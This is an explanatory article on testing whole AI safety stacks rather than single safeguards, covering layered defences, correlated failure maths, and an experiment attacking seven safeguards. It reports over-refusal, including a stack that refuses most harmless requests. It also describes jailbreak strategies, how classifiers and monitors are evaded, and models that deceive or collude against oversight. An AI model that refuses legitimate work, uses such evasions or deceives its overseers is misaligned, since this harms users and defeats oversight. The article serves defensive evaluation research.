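# Evaluating Whole AI Safety Stacks Rather Than Individual Safeguards

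## What a safety stack is and why its parts are usually tested alone

Companies that offer AI models to the public use several protections against misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run other programs that screen its inputs and outputs, and restrict what the surrounding product allows. A safety stack is the full set of safeguards that act on one deployed AI system, including their settings and order.

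Safeguards differ in where they act. A training-time safeguard changes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the data it learns from. An inference-time safeguard acts while the model answers. The usual example is a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A system-level safeguard is part of the product or organisation around the model, such as tool permissions, rate limits and account bans. Developers often group safeguards differently. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses only a model level and a system level, and OpenAI counts its classifiers as system-level. Separating classifiers from account rules is still useful because a classifier labels one conversation within seconds, while an account rule can draw on weeks of behaviour.

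### Two requests on their way through a stack

Suppose a hospital's IT administrator asks an AI coding agent to check the hospital's remote-login server for a newly announced flaw and install the vendor's patch. Someone else asks the same agent to find that flaw in the same server and use it to break in. The two requests use mostly the same words and involve much of the same work.

Developers apply the first safeguards long before either person types anything. They filter the training data, and whatever knowledge the filter removes is unavailable to the administrator as well as the intruder. Safety training then adjusts the trained model's weights, using example requests and the responses the developer wants, so that the model tends to refuse the break-in and help with the patch.

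An input classifier scores each incoming request, often together with the earlier conversation. If the score is below the developer's threshold, the request goes to the model unchanged. If it is above, the stack can block the request or do something milder. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a scheme that sends flagged biology questions to a less capable model.

The model receives whatever has come through, along with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any documents or tool results. It produces an answer, a refusal or a proposed action, such as a command to run on the server. The system prompt can also work as a safeguard. In Anthropic's evaluation, its model Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. But on claude.ai, the company's chat product, safety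 instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

An output classifier receives the draft answer, usually with the request, and releases or withholds it. The draft can contain evidence that the request lacks. For example, an intruder posing as the administrator may send an innocent-looking request, but the draft will still contain attack code.

Tool permissions apply to actions. They let a proposed command run, reject it or hold it for a person's approval. A rule that confines the agent to machines registered to the account holder stops the break-in even if every earlier check has failed, and it never affects the administrator. Natanzi and Tang (2026) make the general point in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write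 to a database.

The last part of the stack is account enforcement, which uses the accumulated record of flags and repeated attempts to respond at the account level, with anything from closer monitoring to a ban. It will probably ban the intruder's account, but an administrator who does security work all week may collect flags too.

### The stack around GPT-6 Astra

A real stack is less tidy than this line of gates. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes its protections in some detail.

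The training-time safeguards are data filtering, partly to reduce personal information, and training against disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity content. OpenAI also trained in a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk.

Two systems guard against misuse while the model answers. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numerical states from which it computes each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. All conversations also go through a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier decides only whether the topic falls under either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a specially trained model that places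 the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. The administrator's patch request would very likely trigger the fast classifier, and the safety reasoner should then clear it.

Another monitor looks for misaligned actions, such as an agent making destructive changes the user didn't request. It runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. It does not cover Astra in one of the company's APIs, and for some requests in another, it cannot link separate calls into one history or pause the conversation. Two customers using the same model may therefore have different safety stacks.

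Through enforcement, a user's past behavior can change how the model answers them later. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold, automatically and sometimes manually, and may move them to the stricter configuration, restrict them or ban them. Vetted professionals can apply for a looser configuration.

### Defence in depth

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It places several barriers in succession so that one fault does not by itself cause an accident. The term is military in origin, and nuclear engineers made it a principle of reactor design, with fuel cladding, a pressure vessel and a containment building each holding back the same radioactive material. The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known image in *Human error: models and management* (2000), where he compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes open, close and move, and an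 accident happens when the holes in every slice briefly line up. Some holes come from operators' mistakes. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers and lie dormant until something triggers them. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, find that practice in the AI industry has largely converged on defence in depth.

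### Measuring safety and usefulness together

The most common measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, on which the attacker succeeds. Counting by attempts and counting by goals can give very different rates. If testers pursue 50 harmful goals with ten attempts each, and 25 attempts succeed, each for a different goal, the rate is 5% by attempts and 50% by goals. In its tests of Astra against attackers who adjust over several turns, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attempts allowed.

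Benign completion is the share of legitimate tasks that the protected system completes when nobody attacks it. A false refusal is a legitimate request that the system blocks or refuses. The benign completion and false refusal rates do not add up to 100%, since a task can also fail because the model makes a mistake or a tool breaks. The invented figures below show why a report needs all three measures.

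| System (100 attack attempts, 100 legitimate tasks) | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Working stack | 6 | 87 | 3 |
| Stack with thresholds set far too low | 1 | 12 | 86 |
| Stack whose tool connection has crashed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crashed system scores best if attack success is the only measure. It also has no false refusals, because it never refuses anything. Its failure shows up only in the benign completion rate.

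Published results contain milder versions of the same problem. OpenAI cautions that some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse.) Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks in which security workers build a proof-of-concept exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. An attack success rate would not have reflected that difference. Even a low false refusal rate matters because most real requests are harmless. At a million harmless requests a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 are refused.

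Each of these measures can describe one safeguard or the whole stack. A component score is the result of testing one safeguard alone. An end-to-end test runs the assembled system that users and attackers face, and residual attack success is how often attacks still succeed in that test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are component scores because the tests ran on the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes in the system card that they measure "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". The remaining 8.5% is therefore not an attacker's chance of success against the deployed product. OpenAI also uses "end-to-end" for the two tiers of its misuse monitor working together, so the term doesn't always refer to the whole stack.

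### Why developers test components

Component tests are popular partly because they take less computation than tests of a whole stack. A fixed set of prompts needs one run per model, whereas one measured portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the attacking models' computation. Component tests are also repeatable. OpenAI ran the same jailbreak prompts on five models and published confidence intervals, so readers can tell a real change from noise. These tests also suit the way companies divide work, because the team that trains refusals and the team that builds classifiers can each improve its own score without waiting for the other to finish.

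The greatest strength of testing safeguards individually is that it locates faults. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that every configuration with production safeguards refused 100% of these requests. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant refused 2.1%. Earlier models had refused all such requests in that condition, so a whole layer of protection had almost stopped working on this task, and the classifiers had hidden the loss. After SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request with the classifiers still off.

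An end-to-end test alone would have passed the faulty version. The fault still mattered because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or a developer may switch them off for trusted users. A test programme therefore needs component scores as well.

### What component scores leave out

Even a perfect set of component scores would not show whether safeguards fail together, how one safeguard changes what another receives, or what an attacker can do against the whole stack.

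Two safeguards share a failure when the same input gets past both. Natanzi and Tang note that attackers get past safety classifiers by changing the script, formatting or language of a request while keeping its meaning. The same changes may also get past the model's refusal training, particularly if both safeguards learned from similar examples. Testing each safeguard separately cannot show this overlap, and multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training may reduce shared failures, but confirming that requires running both safeguards on the same inputs and counting the cases that get past both.

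The slices in Reason's cheese model also have no effect on one another, whereas software safeguards do. In Astra's two-tier monitor, the safety reasoner receives only what the fast classifier flags, so it can't catch a harmful request that the classifier misses. Safety training also changes what later checks receive. The faulty variant that SecureBio tested sometimes replaced a dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one, then kept helping with the evasion method, which could still transfer to dangerous sequences. A classifier that searched answers for dangerous sequences would find none in such a reply, though the production classifiers in this case did block every request. Classifiers that monitor activations depend on the model even more directly. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune these classifiers for each one. Even ordinary text detectors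 perform differently depending on their input. Akinrele and Gowda compared several families of detectors for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model processes, and found that the best detector changed with the test conditions. A detector's score on a standard test set may therefore not hold for the traffic that the rest of the stack lets through.

Holes in Reason's model line up by chance, but an adaptive attacker adjusts to the particular defences they face and looks for holes that line up. Fixed test sets capture little of this. On one set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the first figure is low because attacking models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the improvement is probably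 real, but none were written in response to Astra's own defences. OpenAI's threat model for Astra also includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful whole. Safeguards that judge single steps could be right to allow each one. For example, the intruder at the hospital might ask one account how the login software handles errors, ask a second to tidy up a script, and run the result elsewhere.

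## Why the failure rates of separate safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

Engineers often justify a stack of safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example in which ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, so all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail in the same cases, the whole stack still fails one time in ten. A prediction for a stack calculated from component scores is a composition estimate, and its accuracy depends on where the real safeguards fall between independent failure and complete overlap.

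### The joint failure rate of two safeguards

Suppose we run two safeguards on every attack in a set. For each attack, let b₁ equal 1 if the first safeguard misses it and 0 if the safeguard stops it, and define b₂ the same way for the second. The averages of b₁ and b₂ are the two failure rates, p₁ and p₂. The product b₁b₂ equals 1 only when both safeguards miss, so its average is the joint failure rate.

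The covariance of b₁ and b₂ is, by definition, that average minus p₁p₂. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the simple multiplication and the second is the correction for correlated failure. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the square root is 0.09, so the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. For 1,000 attacks this means:

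| Correlation ρ | Joint failure rate | Attacks the first safeguard misses | Of those, attacks the second stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 100 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.5, multiplication understates the failure rate by a factor of 5.5. The second safeguard is still worth having because it stops 45 attacks that the first one missed. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) make the general point that a second safeguard reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks anything that the first admits. Correlation shrinks that gain, but removes it only when the second safeguard misses everything the first one misses.

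Multiplying failure rates underestimates the joint rate by a larger factor as safeguards improve. If each safeguard fails on 1% of attacks and ρ is again 0.5, both fail on about 0.5% of attacks, roughly fifty times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying.

Correlations are also easy to misread when the failure rates differ, because ρ can then never reach 1. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the maximum ρ is √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))). For example, if a strong filter misses 10% of attacks and a weak one misses 50%, ρ can be at most 0.33. That may look low, but at that value the weak filter misses every attack that the strong one misses, so the two together still miss 10%.

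With three or more safeguards, individual failure rates and the correlation between each pair are not enough to determine the stack's failure rate. For example, a stack might face four equally common kinds of attack, A, B, C and D. The first safeguard misses A and B, the second misses A and C, and the third misses A and D. Each misses half of all attacks, and each pair fails together on 25% of attacks, the same rate as if their failures were independent. But all three miss A, so the stack also fails on 25% of attacks, instead of the 12.5% that multiplication gives.

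*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, uses such an estimate in its safety claims. It multiplies the failure rates of its layers, acknowledges that several of them rely on similar judgements of meaning, and adjusts the result with a formula that gives a value between the product and the worst layer's failure rate. For two safeguards that each have a failure rate of 0.1, a "correlation factor" of 0.5 gives a combined failure rate of about 0.032, but if their failures had a true correlation of 0.5, the combined rate would be 0.055. The factor is a rough allowance for overlap, so replacing it with a measured correlation would give the wrong result.

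Pairs of real safeguards can differ considerably in how correlated their failures are. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that allow or block an AI agent's proposed actions, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. One gate matched text against 174 fixed rules and missed 13.4%. A language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their failures were independent. They missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

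Yang also found that a gate's own accuracy poorly predicted its value in a stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but they caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through. No attacker in this study adapted to the gates, so the near-independence of rules and judges in these test cases may not hold against an attacker who knows the rules.

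These calculations require both safeguards to receive the same inputs. A developer who tests a classifier on one benchmark and refusal training on another knows p₁ and p₂ but cannot calculate ρ. The identity also does not cover a stack in which one safeguard changes what the next one receives.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers found the method attractive for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants because they expected separately written programs to fail independently.

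Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested statistically whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set could have filtered out faults that the programs shared. The researchers then ran every version on the same one million random inputs and compared the output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

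Each of the 27 programs was right on more than 99% of inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that the second failed on. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also raised the possibility that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves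 the common ones. If so, two well-tested safeguards could have low failure rates but highly correlated failures.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that in the experiment's data, groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. The experiment is therefore not proof that redundancy in software doesn't work, although it is sometimes cited as such. Some single programs were still better than some groups of three, so the average doesn't guarantee an improvement for a particular system.

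In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs computed the wrong circle around three points, a mistake that appeared across languages and agents from different companies. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports results from Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five of the models gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

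A safety stack is usually less demanding than a voting system, because only one safeguard has to block an attack. But its designers also rely on the assumption that failures are independent.

### Difficulty as a common cause

A year before that experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs written independently can still fail together. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x.

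Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of θ(x)², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

joint failure = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is again the product of the failure rates. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In almost any realistic case, separately built programs will therefore fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, even when those rates are very low.

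Suppose 800 of 1,000 attacks are written in plain English, and two classifiers both catch all of them. The other 200 are in a language that was rare in the training data, and each classifier independently misses half of those. Each therefore misses 100 of the 1,000 attacks, a rate of 0.1. Multiplying these rates gives 10 joint failures, but the actual number is 50, because all the misses come from the same 200 attacks and a quarter of those get past both classifiers. The correlation between their failures is 0.44, even though neither classifier influences the other and their errors are unrelated within each language.

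Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many more programs a majority-vote system could need when failures are not independent. They assumed programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of inputs. The system would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while a designer who assumed independence would use only five.

Their model assumes that all the programs come from the same kind of development process. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) allows for deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative. In the example, the second classifier might handle the rare language perfectly but miss half of 200 attacks disguised as role-play. Its failure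 rate would still be 0.1, but no attack would get past both classifiers.

This is the theoretical case for combining unlike safeguards, such as Yang's fixed rules and language-model judge, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that a very different method may be much worse, in which case a pair that includes it can fail more often than two versions built by the better method. They conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between components.

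Measuring the correlation between judges does not always reveal its cause. Yang tried to work out how much of it came from some actions being hard for any judge, and how much from similarities between the judges. The share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The distinction matters to developers because a judge from another company may help with shared blind spots but will do less about actions that are hard for every judge.

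### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The programs in these experiments faced random inputs. An attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard, and the phrase "fail together" then becomes ambiguous. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that it might describe:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability** concerns harmful goals. Testers attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, and record whether the same goals are reachable past both.
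- **Prompt-level co-failure** concerns individual inputs. Testers run the same prompts through both safeguards and count those that get past both. The joint-failure identity describes this quantity.
- **The assembled-stack residual** is what an attacker achieves against the whole stack. It is the residual attack success of an end-to-end test.

In an invented example, a stack has a filter that blocks encoded text and a classifier that blocks openly harmful requests. For each of ten harmful goals, testers find a plain prompt that gets past the filter and an encoded prompt that gets past the classifier. Each safeguard can therefore be beaten for every goal, but none of the 20 prompts gets past both. An attacker might still beat the stack by presenting the request as fiction, which is neither encoded nor openly harmful. The testers never needed to try that, so no one can tell from their results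 whether it works.

Suppose a rewriter replaces the filter and paraphrases every prompt before passing it to the classifier, and attackers can find no wording that survives the rewriting. Tested separately, the rewriter and the classifier each fail on all 20 of a new set of prompts. In the stack, the classifier blocks all 20 because the paraphrases no longer contain the odd wording that fooled it.

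| Invented stack | Goals reachable past each safeguard separately | Test prompts that get past both | Goals reached against the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and classifier, fiction fails | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Filter and classifier, fiction works | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Rewriter and classifier | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Two safeguards that stop every attack | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

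Any one of these measurements can change while the other two stay the same, so none of them can replace another. They are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described safeguards as failing "on the same inputs" when each had faced different prompts. The prompt-level figure is useful when most misuse comes from people pasting in known jailbreaks. A developer facing an adaptive attacker needs the residual, and the estimate from separate attacks was too low wherever Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment could detect a difference.

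### Comparing techniques by their failure modes

Some shared failures are impossible to measure in advance because the conditions that would cause them haven't arisen. Dung and Mai tried to assess these by argument. They looked at techniques for making highly capable AI systems safe through training or design, and left out monitoring and other safeguards around the model. A failure mode, in their usage, is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven:

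- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat oversight.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in many other areas.
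- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

They then reasoned through all 49 combinations of seven techniques, drawing on published research where it existed. Their written arguments give the following results.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes it is exposed to |
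|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
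| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, capability; collusion unclear |
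| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | Cost, deception, collusion, generalisation |

The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all of their failure modes. They are also the easiest to add to current training, so a developer could adopt all three and gain little protection. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard training methods, including human feedback and adversarial training, together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model.

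Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate could expose a deceptive model, and most of the conditions that undermine debate do not affect representation engineering. By the table's reasoning, they share only the generalisation problem, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

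A table like this can suggest which pairs of techniques to test for correlated failure, but it cannot supply a value for ρ. Two techniques may be exposed to the same condition and still fail on different occasions, much as two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same goal but to different prompts. The table also gives remote and likely possibilities the same weight. The amount of overlap depends partly on which techniques were selected, because three of the seven are similar and rely on the same training process.

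The individual judgements are also open to dispute. Dung and Mai warn that the AIs in iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but elsewhere they list the technique among those that avoid the failure modes shared by the cheap methods. They call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and expect experiments to change it.

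## An experiment that compares seven safeguards with the stack they form

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on one stack by attacking seven safeguards separately, running shared prompts through all of them, and then attacking the assembled system. They also sent the assembled system harmless requests. Their data therefore let readers compare the stack's safety and usefulness directly with what a developer would predict from its component scores.

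### The stack and the attacks

The main model was Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because nobody can measure whether safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses far more readily. The attacks used 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set that also contains 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones.

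Two kinds of attack adapted to the safeguard they faced. A sentence search tried different combinations of stock sentences around the request and kept those that worked best. A rewriting attack used another language model to reword the prompt based on the target's replies. Each attack ran three times per safeguard, with different random seeds. Each run covered 100 goals, so the attack success rates below are shares of 300 attempts.

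The table lists the safeguards in the order the stack applies them, with their component scores on Vicuna. An attack on the stack succeeds only if it gets past every safeguard.

| Safeguard | How it works | Success of sentence search | Success of rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text to which the model assigns very low probability | 72% | 24% | 8% |
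| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text with a simple formula | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies requests from activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same nearer the input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier that checks requests and answers against a safety policy | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
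| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several copies of the request with altered characters and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| No safeguard | | 74% | 22% | 8% |

### Component scores under different attacks

The guard model cut the sentence search's success rate from 74% to 3%. The aggregator lowered it slightly, and the other five safeguards left it within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

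Some of those five performed very well in a different test. With the same threshold in both tests, the same likelihood filter blocked 100% of prompts that ended in a fixed adversarial suffix, a string of text added to defeat refusals, but 0% of the fluent prompts from the sentence search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their plain form but none of the fluent prompts, because the attack had pushed all their scores below the probe's threshold.

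The guard model's score also depended on the attack. The rewriting attack got past it on 19% of attempts, despite trying a median of only 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the sentence search. Against every other safeguard, the rewriting attack did much worse than the sentence search, as its smaller budget would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation for the guard's result is that it recognises recombined stock sentences as a jailbreak, while the rewriting model makes the request look harmless. A developer who had run only the sentence search would have measured a failure rate for the guard about a sixth as high as the rewriting attack's 19%.

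### What repeated attacks on an unprotected model show

The six safeguards other than the guard model form 15 pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which goals the sentence search reached past each safeguard, and the correlations within these pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Correlations this high could lead a reader to conclude that the safeguards have the same weaknesses.

To test that reading, the researchers compared the three runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards. The correlations between those runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. These correlations can only come from the goals, the attack and the grading, because no safeguard was present. Some goals are easier to reach than others, and any two runs will tend to succeed on the easy ones.

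Five of the 15 pairs had a correlation above 0.62, but none exceeded it by more than 0.026. The three control figures differed by 0.094, and the typical 95% confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the correlation for any pair of safeguards from the correlation between two attacks on an unprotected model. The rewriting attack gave the same result with lower correlations. Its control correlation was 0.30, and no pair exceeded that by more than 0.030.

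Once Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each harmful goal succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation between the safeguards' failures fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. The safeguards are not independent, since they fail on the same goals far more often than chance would produce, but the drop removes the grounds for blaming this overlap on a similarity between two particular safeguards. This is Eckhardt and Lee's point about difficulty, applied to harmful goals instead of program inputs.

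If difficulty is the main cause, training the model to refuse the requests that are easiest to extract may help more than replacing a safeguard. But the confidence intervals are wide, so shared design could still have a moderate effect that a sample of 100 goals is too small to detect.

### Why inactive safeguards look perfectly correlated

Those correlations concern goals, and the prompts differed for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent the same 800 prompts through every safeguard. These were the final prompts from one run of all eight searches (seven against safeguards and one against the bare model).

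The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt. The model's own answer came back all 800 times with each safeguard, so the two sets of results were identical. Any other safeguard that did nothing would have matched them too. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the two share every weakness and that one is redundant, which is how a correlation of 1 is usually interpreted.

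Running the same prompts on the undefended model shows that four of the seven safeguards changed little. Their results had a correlation of 0.94 or higher with the undefended model's, where 1 would mean the safeguard changed nothing. The guard model, which blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, had a correlation of 0.07.

A high block rate can mislead in the same way. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of them would have succeeded, so its correlation was lower, at 0.52.

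### Predicted and measured attack success

The researchers predicted each stack's attack success by counting the goals that the attack had reached against every one of its safeguards when each was tested separately. This estimate is more careful than multiplying the separate success rates because it accounts for overlap in the goals reached. For the six safeguards other than the guard, multiplication would give about 14%, while counting shared goals gives 47%.

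| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

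The prediction was too optimistic for every stack whose safeguards failed often enough to allow a comparison. The six-safeguard stack beat its best component by about 7 points, but the gain predicted from the component scores was 17. No pair beat the better of its two safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. Their control suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of it. The attack's success depends partly on luck, and each separate search against a safeguard can fail by chance. Suppose two safeguards do nothing. The attack succeeds on 74% of goals against each, and the two runs have a correlation of 0.62. By the joint-failure identity, both runs succeed on about 67% of goals, which is the predicted success rate for the pair. An attack on the pair itself would still succeed on 74% of goals. This produces a 7-point gap without any interaction,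 and the measured gaps for the four pairs are between 7 and 9 points.

The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic come close to this imaginary case. Together they blocked almost none of the shared prompts on Vicuna, yet their predicted and measured rates differ by 7 points. Search luck probably contributes to the 10-point gap for the six-safeguard stack too, since six separate searches offer more chances for one of them to miss a reachable goal. Whether the error comes from search luck or from interaction between safeguards, a developer can't rely on the prediction. Repeating each component search, and counting a goal as reachable if any run reaches it, might correct some of the error from search luck, but it would not correct error caused by interaction.

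The full stack showed no measurable gap between predicted and actual attack success. The attack succeeded 7 times in 300, compared with 5 predicted from the component scores and 9 with the guard alone. These counts are too small to tell apart. The evidence against the prediction therefore comes from stacks without the guard, which was the strongest safeguard.

### How a stack refuses requests that no safeguard refuses alone

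The results for harmless requests are better evidence of interaction because nobody searches for new prompts in this test, so search luck plays no part. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the safeguards separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests. A stack in which any safeguard can veto should refuse those 60. The assembled stack refused 83 in all three runs, including 23 that every safeguard had let through on its own.

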